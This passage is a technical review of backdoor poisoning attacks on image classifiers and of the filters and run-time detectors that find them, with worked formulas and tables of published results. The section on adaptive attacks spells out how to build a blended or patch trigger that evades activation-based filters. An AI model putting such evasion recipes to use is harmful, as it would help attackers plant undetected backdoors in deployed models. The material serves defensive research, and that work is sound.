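Changing the labels had a much clearer effect on the angle. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues assigned the target label to triggered images from only one source class and trained the network to classify triggered images from other classes normally. The network then had to check both the trigger and the class. The angle fell from 79 degrees to between 47 and 50 for the patch, and from 73 to between 50 and 52 for the blend. For the warp it was between 50 and 53. The three triggers had nearly the same angle, even though the patch covered a small corner and the other two covered the whole image. TaCT uses a similar labelling scheme, which may also explain its low silhouette score.

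The confidence required in training also affects the angle. When Zhang and colleagues set the training target for poisoned images to a probability of 0.2, the patch's angle fell to 66 degrees and the blend's to 63, although ASR remained at 100%. This fits the dominant-signal explanation, since a less confident prediction needs a smaller lead over the other classes. However, the experiment didn't measure the distance between latent representations.

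### How strongly the network learns the trigger

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give the idea of a dominant trigger a precise form that does not mention latent representations. They call any property that an image either has or lacks a feature. Let g(k) be the average performance on images with a certain feature, after training on exactly k other images that have it. The strength of the feature is the benefit of one more example:

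s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Khaddaj and colleagues' defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and they regard latent separability as a different assumption, which an attacker can violate. A feature is strong if one more training image containing it helps the model a lot with other images containing it. For example, one more picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, while one more picture containing grass helps very little with pictures of grass.

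By this standard, a warp is a weaker feature than a patch, because Qi and colleagues' data-only version of WaNet needed nearly seven times as many poisoned images as BadNets.

Differences in attack strength could also explain why Blended separates less than ISSBA. If we leave out TaCT because of its unusual labels, the silhouette scores of Qi and colleagues' other five attacks mostly fall as ASR falls, from BadNets down to Blended. Five attacks are too few to establish a rule, but Tajalli and colleagues' repeated WaNet runs showed a similar pattern.

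A more intense trigger in the training data does not always produce a stronger response. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified setting with two classes. Clean examples form two random clouds with different centres and the same shape. The attacker takes some examples from one class, adds a shift of size α in a fixed direction v, and gives them the other label. The learner fits a linear classifier to data with about as many dimensions as examples. The trigger used at test time stays the same size whatever the value of α.

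With a squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, the classifier's average weight along v is approximately

w(α) = Aα / (B + Kα²)

where A, B and K are positive and do not depend on α. The weight is largest at α = √(B/K). At twice that strength it is 80% of its maximum, and at four times that strength it is 47%. The decline occurs because the trigger's contribution to the score is its size multiplied by the weight, so a small weight is enough to fit a very large training trigger. A smaller trigger at test time then has too little effect. Clean accuracy rises with α because the poisoned examples, once they are easy to fit, distort the rest of the classifier less.

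Flynn and colleagues found the same patterns in a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, with a 2 by 2 patch and a poisoning rate of 5%. Chen and colleagues' face-recognition results also fit, since training on stronger noise made the network less responsive to a faint trigger.

The theory covers accuracy and attack success, not latent separation, but the formula does suggest a consequence. The trigger's average contribution to the score of a poisoned training image is

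α × w(α) = Aα² / (B + Kα²)

This keeps rising with α and levels off at A/K. In this model, a stronger training trigger therefore makes poisoned training images stand out more, even after it starts to weaken the attack at test time. A training-set filter and a run-time detector could measure quite different amounts of separation in the same network.

Flynn and colleagues' theory and the earlier bounds of Wang, Kundu and colleagues agree that the attack works best when the trigger lies in the direction where clean data vary least. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, study the extreme case, a direction that clean data do not use at all. They prove that a linear model with a backdoor in that direction behaves on clean data exactly like one without a backdoor, so in this case the backdoor is a separate rule.

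### High-frequency traces

The excess high-frequency energy of patches and blends lies in directions where clean images vary little. By this theory, it should help the attack, but it can also make the trigger easier to detect.

Zeng and colleagues tested how well a separate network could detect this excess without access to the backdoored model. They trained it on the frequencies of clean CIFAR-10 images and of copies they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blends. It detected 90.5% of BadNets images and 96.3% of Blended ones. The published accuracies imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of clean images. A detector trained on pixels found only 1.4% of the BadNets images and 30.9% of the Blended ones.

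The blend was slightly easier to find than the patch in the frequency data, although blended images usually separate less from clean ones in latent representations. A trigger can leave a clear trace in the image without producing a large gap inside the classifier, because the classifier may respond to some other aspect of the trigger.

The frequency traces also depend on what clean images look like. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to traffic signs, it caught 99.6% of BadNets images and 96.2% of Blended ones, but its accuracy implies that it flagged about 63% of clean signs too. Further tuning reduced these false alarms but lowered detection of Blended images to 45.7%.

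These tests did not include WaNet or ISSBA, and the two triggers may well leave different traces. WaNet averages neighbouring pixels, which tends to smooth an image, so it probably adds less high-frequency energy than a blend and may remove some. ISSBA's encoder repeatedly enlarges small grids of values. Zeng and colleagues attribute high-frequency traces in other machine-generated images to this kind of enlargement, so ISSBA's noise could contain them too.

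## How well do activation-based filters find spread triggers compared with patches?

On CIFAR-10 with few poisoned images, some older filters remove nearly every BadNets image but no blended ones. The best newer filters find almost all images of both kinds.

### Why one filter misses a gap that another finds

Spectral Signatures, the test by Tran, Li and Mądry, scores images along the one direction in which a class's latent representations vary most. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, in which many parties train one model without pooling their data, still uses a version of this score. As in the earlier WaNet example, poisoned images add variance in the direction that separates them from clean ones. If they make up a share ε of the class, and the centres of the two groups are a distance d apart, the added variance is

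ε(1 − ε)d²

Suppose 150 of the 5,150 images in a class are poisoned. The poisoned fraction ε is then about 0.029, and a shift of d adds about 0.028d² to the variance, so a shift of 10 adds 2.8 and a shift of 5 adds 0.7. If each group has a variance of 1 in the shift direction, the totals are 3.8 and 1.7. Suppose also that the clean images have a variance of 2 in some other direction. The test finds the larger shift, because 3.8 is more than 2, but misses the smaller one, even though the centres are still five standard deviations apart and the groups hardly overlap.

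Small marks on CIFAR-10 images can produce the larger kind of shift. When Tran and colleagues added marked cars to the "cat" class, the largest singular value, which measures spread along the main direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

SPECTRE, a later filter, can detect the smaller shift by whitening the representations, which means rescaling them so that clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the clean variance of 2 falls to 1, while the variance in the poisoned direction stays at 1.7 and is now the largest. SPECTRE then scores each image with QUE, which gives more weight to directions with unusually high variance, and removes the images with the highest scores.

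Whitening needs the clean covariance, the table of variances and correlations among the clean images' activations. The defender doesn't know which images are clean, so this table has to be estimated. An estimate from all the images would include the poison, so whitening would shrink the 1.7 to 1 as well, and no direction would stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which a few outliers can't change much.

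*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which builds on SPECTRE, describes the worst case for two shortcuts in whitening. If the filter skips whitening, the poisoned images can all lie near the middle of the data along the direction it chooses. The filter then removes only clean images, which raises the poisoned share. If the filter whitens with an ordinary covariance estimate, the direction it chooses is effectively random.

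Activation Clustering takes a different approach. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) reduces the last hidden layer's activations to fewer dimensions and divides each class into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm looks for two centres that minimise the total squared distance from each image to its nearest centre. With n₁ clean and n₂ poisoned images, separating the two groups lowers the total by

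n₁n₂d² / (n₁ + n₂)

In the example, isolating the poisoned images lowers the total by about 14,600 for a shift of 10 and 3,600 for a shift of 5. K-means can instead halve the class along the direction with a variance of 2, which lowers the total by about 6,600 if the images follow a bell curve in that direction. The algorithm should therefore isolate the poisoned images at a shift of 10 and halve the class at a shift of 5.

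K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the filter needs another rule to decide whether one of them is poisoned. One simple rule removes any cluster that holds less than 35% of the class. If k-means splits the class in half, both clusters pass and the filter removes nothing. Guo and colleagues report that k-means can perfectly separate images with visible triggers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but fails in many other cases. One later method replaced k-means with a Gaussian mixture and chose the number of clusters automatically.

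SCAn, the method of *Demon in the Variant* (2019), treats each representation as the sum of a vector typical of its group and a variation that follows the same distribution in every class. It tests whether one group or a mixture of two fits each class better. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, derive the score of a poisoned class as

[n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (u₁ − u₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (u₁ − u₂)

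where u₁ and u₂ are the centres of the two groups and S is the covariance of the shared variation. Everything after the square brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures a gap relative to the normal variation in its direction.

For the smaller shift, the squared distance is 25 and the score is about 3,600. SCAn flags a class only if its score is unusually high compared with the other classes, and natural variety can also produce high scores. For example, 5,000 clean airplane pictures would score 5,000 if they formed two equal groups only two standard deviations apart, such as planes in the air and planes on the ground.

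These margins are narrow, and doubling the poisoned images from 150 to 300 would probably let all three filters find the group they missed. The shift of 5 would then give a total variance of 2.3, above the clean maximum of 2. Separating the poison would lower the k-means total by 7,100, compared with 6,700 for halving the class, and the SCAn score would also rise to 7,100.

### Four filters on the same attacks

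Qi and colleagues ran these four filters on their CIFAR-10 attacks with 150 and then 300 poisoned images. The table gives the elimination rate, the share of poisoned images each filter removed.

| Filter | BadNets, 150 | Blended, 150 | ISSBA, 150 | BadNets, 300 | Blended, 300 | ISSBA, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 63.5% | 100% | 67.0% | 19.3% |
| Activation Clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 85.3% | 0% |
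| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 94.7% | 97.0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The results for Blended fit the worked example well. With 150 blended images, Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none of them and essentially no clean images. That is what would happen if k-means split the class in half and no class had an unusual SCAn score. With 300, both filters removed most of the blended images. SPECTRE found the blended images at both counts, so they were separable even when there were only 150.

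The results for ISSBA are harder to explain. Activation Clustering failed at both amounts of poison. Spectral Signatures did much worse with more poison, which the variance formula does not predict. Chance may be part of the reason, because the main results are averages of three training runs, and a filter can succeed completely in one run and fail in the next. Activation Clustering's average was close to a third for each of the other three attacks, which would fit success in about one run out of three.

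The elimination rate also doesn't measure how many clean images a filter removes or whether the backdoor still works after filtering. The next table covers the attacks with 150 poisoned images. Without a filter, the ASR was 99.9% for BadNets, 89.0% for Blended and 95.3% for ISSBA.

| Filter | Clean images removed: BadNets | Blended | ISSBA | ASR after retraining: BadNets | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
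| Spectral Signatures | 4.2% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 58.6% | 1.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 87.8% | 95.3% |
| SCAn | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 87.8% | 0.9% |
| SPECTRE | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5.7% | 1.0% |

Spectral Signatures left an average of about 69 blended images and 55 ISSBA images in the training set. The remaining blended images still gave an ASR of 58.6%, but the ISSBA backdoor disappeared. In a separate test, 50 blended images gave an ASR of 69.7%. An imperfect filter can therefore be good enough against ISSBA, probably because a model needs more examples to learn ISSBA's varying noise.

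Spectral Signatures removes more clean images than SPECTRE mostly because it filters more classes. In these tests, Spectral Signatures removed 225 images, or one and a half times the number poisoned, from each of the ten classes, while SPECTRE removed 225 from only the class that looked most suspicious. Both settings assume that the defender knows roughly how many images are poisoned. Qi and colleagues also trained models with and without random image alterations and reported whichever gave the better defence result, so a real defender should expect somewhat worse results.

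BadNets is an unusually easy patch to find. With 150 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures removed 87.8% of them for the input-aware attack, 94.4% for the clean-label attack and 62.9% for TaCT, all of which use local triggers. The TaCT figure is slightly below the one for ISSBA, and the poisoned TaCT images that the filter missed still produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.4%. Spread triggers look much harder to find when compared with BadNets alone, but the difference is smaller when they are compared with local triggers in general. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in all six attacks.

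Wu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10 and found that ASR after Activation Clustering or Spectral Signatures mostly rose with the rate. They suggest that these filters miss more images when there are more to find. A filter that removes 95% of 5,000 poisoned images still leaves 250, which is more than Qi and colleagues used in their main attacks.

### Traffic signs and larger photographs

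The ranking of filters also changes with the data set. Qi and colleagues tested a patch and a blend on GTSRB and on Imagenette, whose pictures are much larger than CIFAR-10's. They used more poisoned images for the patches than for the blends, which made the patches easier to learn but also left more poisoned images for the filters to find.

| Data set | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
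|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | BadNets | 0.5% | 100% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GTSRB | Blended | 0.3% | 70.9% | 84.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Imagenette | Firefox-logo patch | 1% | 70.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imagenette | Blended noise | 0.3% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On traffic signs, SPECTRE removed every BadNets image but no blended ones, although Activation Clustering found 85% of the blended images. SPECTRE cleans only one of the 43 classes and may have chosen the wrong one, which would leave all the poisoned images in place however well they separate from clean ones. Spectral Signatures avoids that risk by filtering every class, but it removed 17.8% of the clean signs in the Blended test and 25.2% in the BadNets test.

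On Imagenette, Activation Clustering and SCAn missed the patch trigger as completely as they missed the blended one, so the trigger's spread can't explain their failures there. Settings that work on CIFAR-10 may not suit a different data set.

### A blend and a patch built to evade filters

Qi and colleagues also designed attacks to reduce latent separation, using the same basic idea for a blended trigger and for patches. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them the target label, and adds it to others but keeps their true labels. The network can no longer fit the data by predicting the target label whenever the trigger is present. The training triggers are also weaker than the one used at test time, so that the test-time trigger can still produce the target label despite the correctly labelled examples.

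In the blended version, the attacker cuts the trigger picture into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each of 300 training images at 15% opacity. Of these images, 150 get the target label and 150 keep their own. At test time, the attacker blends in the whole picture at 20% opacity. The patch version uses four different patches. The attacker puts one faint patch on each of 450 training images, gives 150 of them the target label and leaves the other 300 correctly labelled. At test time, two opaque patches activate the backdoor.

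Without a filter, the adaptive blend had an ASR of 76.5% and the adaptive patches 97.5%. Spectral Signatures removed 13.3% of the poisoned images for the blend and 10.0% for the patches, while removing images from the class at random would have caught about 4%. SPECTRE removed 6.9% for the blend and none for the patches. Activation Clustering and SCAn removed no poisoned images for either trigger. The patches were therefore at least as hard to find as the blend once the attacker had changed the labels and weakened the training triggers.

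Further tests of the blend separated these two changes:

| Version of the blend | ASR without a filter | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 96.4% |
| Weak, partial training triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| Correctly labelled triggered images only | 52.1% | 28.0% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% |

The correctly labelled images did more to hide the poison than the weaker triggers did, which supports the view that labelling matters more than trigger area. These images also reduced ASR, but the weaker training triggers recovered much of the loss. Qi and colleagues found that both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when the number of poisoned images approached 1,000.

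### Checking one input at a time

A run-time detector may see only one triggered image, so it can't look for a cluster. The simplest alternative is to measure the input's Mahalanobis distance from trusted images of the class that the model predicts. If r is the input's latent representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted ones, the squared distance is

D² = (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

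The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², divides each deviation by the normal variation in its direction, which effectively whitens the data. With 64 activations that follow a bell curve, D² averages 64 for clean images, and about 5% of them score above 84. A trigger that shifts the representation by five standard deviations adds 25 on average, so a threshold of 84 would catch about 60% of triggered images. It would catch nearly all of them if the shift were ten standard deviations. These rates don't depend on how many other triggered images there are. The smaller shift is harder to detect because random variation in the other 63 directions partly hides it.

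Estimating Σ is also difficult. A 64-number representation has 2,080 separate variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from a few dozen trusted images. Pooling the classes, as SCAn does, provides more data but assumes that all classes vary in the same way. Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of the features they tested were not normally distributed.

Their own detector, Beatrix, measures how strongly pairs of channels activate together. In a convolutional network, each channel of a layer produces a grid of activations, one for each position in the image. Beatrix multiplies two channels' activations position by position and adds up the products. The sums for all pairs form a table called the Gram matrix.

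Suppose two channels each have the activations (2, 0, 2, 0) at four positions. Multiplying the two channels' activations at each position and adding the products gives 8. If a trigger changes the second channel to (0, 2, 0, 2), the sum falls to 0, although each channel's average is still 1. Many networks average each channel over all positions before the final layer, so this change would not affect that layer's input.

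The full procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the Gram matrix, and repeat the calculation with the activations raised to higher powers, which emphasises the strongest ones. Powers up to four are usually enough.
2. For each entry, find the median over trusted images of the predicted class and the median distance from that median.
3. Allow a range of ten times that distance on either side of the median, and measure how far the new input falls outside the range.
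4. Average these excesses over all entries, and flag the input if the result exceeds a threshold set on trusted images.

Beatrix uses medians, which are less sensitive than means to a few odd values. Ma and colleagues normally used 30 trusted images per class, and Beatrix could still identify the poisoned class when five of the 30 contained the trigger.

The next table gives its results on individual inputs. For some tests, Ma and colleagues report precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Half the inputs in those test sets contained triggers, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the precision and the detection rate.

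| Data set | Trigger | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | fixed patches | 97.2% | about 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | input-aware marks | 99.0% | about 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 89.9% | 5% |
| GTSRB | fixed patches | 99.8% | about 4% |
| GTSRB | ReFool reflections | 98.5% | 1% |
| ImageNet | ISSBA | 98.5% | about 1% |

Beatrix detected the full-image reflections and ISSBA's noise about as well as the patches, though the ISSBA comparison is less direct because there is no patch result on ImageNet. It did worse on WaNet, missing about one triggered image in ten at a slightly higher false-alarm rate than for patches.

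SCAn did much worse as a run-time detector. It flagged 91.0% of inputs with fixed patches on CIFAR-10, 28.6% with input-aware marks and 45.8% with ISSBA on ImageNet. The input-aware marks are local, so this gap has more to do with how the trigger varies between images than with the area it covers. SCAn is also poorly suited to this task because it needs about 50 triggered inputs before it can reliably detect more.

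Ma and colleagues also tested whether each method could identify the poisoned class in 20 ISSBA models. Beatrix found 17 without wrongly flagging any clean class. SCAn found eight and wrongly flagged three. Activation Clustering found 18 but wrongly flagged 33, so most of its alarms were false. Qi and colleagues got a much better result on ISSBA, where SCAn removed 91.8% of poisoned images. Their test used CIFAR-10 and a different network, and SCAn's performance depends heavily on how much poison is present, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

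After scoring individual images, Beatrix decides which class is poisoned using a statistical test that is more flexible than Mahalanobis distance. When Ma and colleagues replaced that test with Mahalanobis distance, the number of poisoned classes found in ten input-aware CIFAR-10 models fell from ten to one. On 43 traffic-sign models, it fell from 41 to 33. These results do not measure how well Mahalanobis distance would flag individual inputs.

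### Searching every layer

FLARE, the filter by Hou and colleagues, uses activations from all hidden layers to find poisoned training images, because the layer where these images separate from clean ones varies between attacks. It first trains a network on the suspect data. Each channel's normalisation step records the mean and variance of its activations, and FLARE uses these to calculate how typical each of an image's activations is. It then represents the image as a list of the least typical value from every channel in the network.

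FLARE then reduces the lists to fewer dimensions and divides the data set into two clusters, without sorting it by class first. The last layers pull different classes apart, which could split the clean images into many clusters, so FLARE drops those layers one by one until the clean images stay together. Finally, it raises the density required for images to count as one cluster and removes the cluster that holds together over the wider range of densities. This assumes that images with the same trigger are packed more tightly than clean images.

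Hou and colleagues tested FLARE with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. For every attack, including WaNet, they assumed the attacker controls only the data. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images removed, then the share of clean images removed.

| Labels | Attack | Activation Clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | BadNets | 99.5% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% |
| All-to-one | Blended | 0.0% / 6.1% | 100% / 0.0% |
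| All-to-one | WaNet | 90.4% / 0.0% | 98.1% / 0.0% |
| All-to-one | ISSBA | 99.9% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% |
| All-to-all | BadNets | 0.0% / 10.0% | 100% / 0.0% |
| All-to-all | Blended | 0.0% / 10.0% | 99.6% / 0.0% |
| All-to-all | WaNet | 0.0% / 10.0% | 95.8% / 0.0% |
| All-to-all | ISSBA | 0.0% / 10.0% | 99.7% / 0.3% |

Activation Clustering's results depended far more on how the labels were changed than on the type of trigger. It found nearly all the all-to-one patches and none of the all-to-all ones. In the all-to-all tests, it removed about a tenth of the clean images, roughly the number in one class. Accuracy after retraining fell to about 83%, which suggests that most of the removed images came from a single class.

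The 0% detection rate for all-to-one Blended may be an error. Hou and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0% after retraining on the filtered data, which is implausible if the filter left all 5,000 blended images in that data.

Activation Clustering's usual order reversed on Tiny-ImageNet, where it removed none of the all-to-one BadNets images but 46.5% of the blended ones and 62.2% of the warped ones. The target class had about 20 poisoned images for every genuine one, so the smaller cluster would not be the poison. FLARE removed 100% of the BadNets images, nearly 100% of the blended ones and 93.7% of the warped ones.

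WaNet was the hardest of these four attacks for FLARE in every test that included it. With random false labels on CIFAR-10, FLARE removed 80.5% of the warped images, compared with at least 98.6% of the poisoned images from each of the other three attacks. Hou and colleagues say that WaNet's noise-mode images make clean and poisoned data harder to distinguish, which may be part of the reason. Without the step that drops the last layers, the share of clean images that FLARE removed rose from 0% to 20.2%.

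FLARE also removed nearly all the poisoned images for BadNets and ISSBA at poisoning rates as low as 2%, but 2% is still 1,000 images, compared with 150 in Qi and colleagues' main tests. Against the adaptive patches at a rate of 10%, it removed 92.1% of the poisoned images and 1.1% of the clean ones. This is a strong result, but the large amount of poison probably helped, since Qi and colleagues found that the same attack loses much of its stealth at around 1,000 images.

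## How do detectors fare that do not rely on activation clusters?

Several older defences look for backdoors without grouping activations, but most assume that the trigger is small or that one fixed pattern works on every image. WaNet and ISSBA break these assumptions, and each evaded such defences in the paper that introduced it. Later tests support this result more strongly for WaNet than for ISSBA. Some newer detectors make no assumption about the trigger's shape and find triggers spread across the image about as reliably as patches.

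### Searching for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest pattern that sends images to each class, needs no triggered images. It mixes a candidate pattern T into clean images through a mask m:

x' = (1 − m)x + mT

This is the formula for a blend, except that the opacity m can differ from pixel to pixel. The search penalises the sum of all the opacities, which keeps the mask small. Neural Cleanse then calculates an anomaly index for each class, which is the distance of its mask size from the median divided by the typical distance. It flags the model if a mask smaller than the median has an index above 2.

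The penalty on mask size suits patches because they need only small masks. On a 32 by 32 image, an opaque 3 by 3 patch has a mask size of 9, while a full-image blend at 20% opacity has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024 ≈ 205. Even a clean model has some pattern that makes it classify most images as airplanes. If the masks for such patterns have a size of about 100, the full blend's mask won't look unusually small, although the search may find a smaller pattern that also activates the backdoor. No fixed mask and pattern can reproduce a warp, because a warp moves an image's pixels instead of mixing in another picture.

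Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet, trained with noise mode, against Neural Cleanse, which flags a model as backdoored if its anomaly index exceeds 2. WaNet scored below 2 on all four of their data sets, and lower than a clean model on MNIST and CIFAR-10. All-to-all versions also passed.

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample Specific Triggers*, Neural Cleanse gave ISSBA a lower anomaly index than either the opaque or the faint white square. The patterns it reconstructed for the squares resembled the real triggers, while the one for ISSBA looked meaningless. The paper argues that reconstruction works only if every image has the same trigger, but a reconstructed pattern only has to activate the backdoor, not resemble the trigger. ISSBA noise made for one face usually activated the backdoor on other faces, so a fixed pattern could activate it, even if Neural Cleanse did not find a small one.

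### Heat maps and quiet neurons

Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the image regions that raised a class score. It adds up the activation grids of the channels in a late convolutional layer, weighting each channel by how strongly it affects the score. A patch that determines the label usually shows up as a hot spot. SentiNet, a detector based on Grad-CAM, looks for recurring hot spots, so it needs a trigger that is compact and shared across images.

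In the ISSBA paper, the heat maps highlighted both square triggers but not ISSBA's noise. Nguyen and Tran found that WaNet's heat maps looked like those of a clean model. Both teams judged example images by eye and gave no detection rates. The results are unsurprising, since a trigger that covers the whole image has no particular region to highlight. An ordinary full-image blend would probably escape detection for the same reason, but neither team tested one with heat maps.

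Fine-Pruning, a repair method, runs clean images through the model and removes the least active neurons first, on the assumption that the backdoor's neurons stay inactive until a trigger appears. In the ISSBA tests, removing 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer cut the faint square's ASR to below 10%. The opaque square's ASR also dropped sharply, but ISSBA's stayed above 95%. With WaNet, clean accuracy was never much higher than ASR during pruning, so no stopping point gave both high clean accuracy and a low ASR.

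These results show that WaNet and ISSBA do not depend on quiet neurons, but other kinds of pruning may still work. For example, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which targets sensitive neurons, nearly eliminated WaNet in the CIFAR-10 test described earlier.

The poisoning rate also affects how well repair works. Wu and colleagues group Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse with methods that fine-tune the model on a small set of clean images. As the poisoning rate increased, ASR after these defences first rose and then fell sharply. To find out why, they tested plain fine-tuning against a clean-label attack. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, which left little to adjust. At 10% it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the neurons' responses to triggered images much more. They suggest that larger weight changes weaken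 the backdoor.

### Overlaying other pictures

STRIP typically mixes each input with 100 clean images at equal strength. Its measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities on each mixture:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 if the model assigns all probability to one class, and about 3.3 if ten classes are equally likely. Mixing a frog image with a truck image usually spreads the probability across classes, but if the frog image has a trigger patch, the mixture may still get the target label with high confidence. STRIP therefore flags inputs whose mixtures have low average entropy.

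The ISSBA paper classes STRIP among the defences that need the same trigger on every image, but STRIP tests each input separately and never compares triggers. It needs a trigger that still works at half strength when mixed with another picture. Mixing reduces a 20% blend to 10%, which may be too faint for some networks. It also halves the strength of ISSBA's noise and puts it on a picture the encoder did not make it for. Nguyen and Tran explain that the overlay breaks up WaNet's warp, and they found that WaNet's entropy was in the same range as a clean model's. ISSBA's entropy was higher than that of either square trigger.

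Three later papers each introduced a detector and also tested STRIP on CIFAR-10: *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024). They report AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

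| STRIP as tested by | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 0.989 | not tested | 0.475 | 0.498 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.395 | 0.364 |
| Hou and colleagues | 0.931 | 0.453 | 0.469 | 0.364 |

STRIP detected the patch but did no better than guessing on WaNet and ISSBA. The two lowest ISSBA figures may not be independent, because both papers also report the same F1 score. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model was usually less certain about mixtures of triggered images than about mixtures of clean ones. A weakened trigger could cause this by shifting predictions towards the target class for some mixtures but not for others.

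STRIP detected ISSBA better on other datasets. With the same network design, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.641 on traffic signs, 0.685 on CIFAR-100 and 0.767 on Tiny-ImageNet. These figures are above chance but too low for a reliable detector.

### Corrupting the image or amplifying the model

TeCo, a detector by Liu and colleagues, needs only the model's predicted labels, with no clean images and no access to the weights. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level that changes the predicted label, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

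Clean images tend to fail at similar levels of corruption, while a trigger may survive some corruptions and quickly fail under others. With five kinds of corruption, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, with a standard deviation of 0.49, while a triggered image might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.45.

SCALE-UP, by Guo and colleagues, makes five copies of an image, multiplying the pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and capping them at the maximum brightness. Its score is the share of copies that keep the original label. On a scale from 0 to 1, a dark pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, while a pixel of 0.5 reaches 1 in the first copy. Most clean images soon lose their label, but triggered ones often keep it. Guo and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified model as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, which is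 far more poison than most of the attacks described here use.

IBD-PSC, by Hou and colleagues, amplifies the model's parameters instead of the image. Many networks have batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations with a learned multiplier and offset. IBD-PSC multiplies both by 1.5 in the last few of these layers, amplifying enough layers for the altered model to misclassify more than 60% of 100 clean images. It then makes four more copies, each with one more amplified layer than the last, and averages the probability that the five copies give to the label predicted by the original model. If the average is above 0.9, it flags the image as containing a trigger.

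Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that sufficiently large activations send any input to the target class. A clean frog then stops being a "frog", while a triggered frog already has the target label and keeps it. They tested all three detectors on CIFAR-10 and on 200 ImageNet classes:

| Data set | Detector | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TeCo | 0.998 | 0.675 | 0.923 | 0.901 |
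| CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP | 0.962 | 0.644 | 0.672 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 | IBD-PSC | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet | TeCo | 0.978 | 0.958 | 0.903 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet | SCALE-UP | 0.967 | 0.531 | 0.563 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet | IBD-PSC | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.967 | 0.989 |

SCALE-UP did poorly on Blended and WaNet but detected ISSBA almost as well as the patch. Brightening the images may have caused the failures by turning large areas white, which erases the blended picture and the edges that reveal the warp. But ISSBA's noise also covers bright areas, so this can't be the whole explanation. The ISSBA result also shows that SCALE-UP can detect a trigger that covers the whole image.

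Liu and colleagues report a much higher AUROC of 0.935 for TeCo on Blended. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, TeCo scored 0.911 on BadNets, 0.915 on WaNet and 0.868 on ISSBA. With MobileViT, a small transformer-based network, TeCo detected the BadNets patch less reliably than the spread triggers, scoring 0.682 on BadNets and above 0.91 on Blended, WaNet and ISSBA.

IBD-PSC has the best results in the table, but AUROC hides a weakness. If amplification pushes everything towards the target class, genuine images of that class should also keep their label and look suspicious. The false-alarm rates on CIFAR-10 bear this out for the spread triggers:

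| Trigger | Clean target-class images flagged | Other clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Blended | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| WaNet | 69.2% | 8.2% |
| ISSBA | 17.2% | 0.6% |

In the WaNet model, IBD-PSC rejected more than two-thirds of the clean images from the target class. This barely affects the AUROC, because only a tenth of CIFAR-10's clean images belong to that class. Hou and colleagues' own WaNet result contradicts their claim that the detector works whether or not a clean image comes from the target class.

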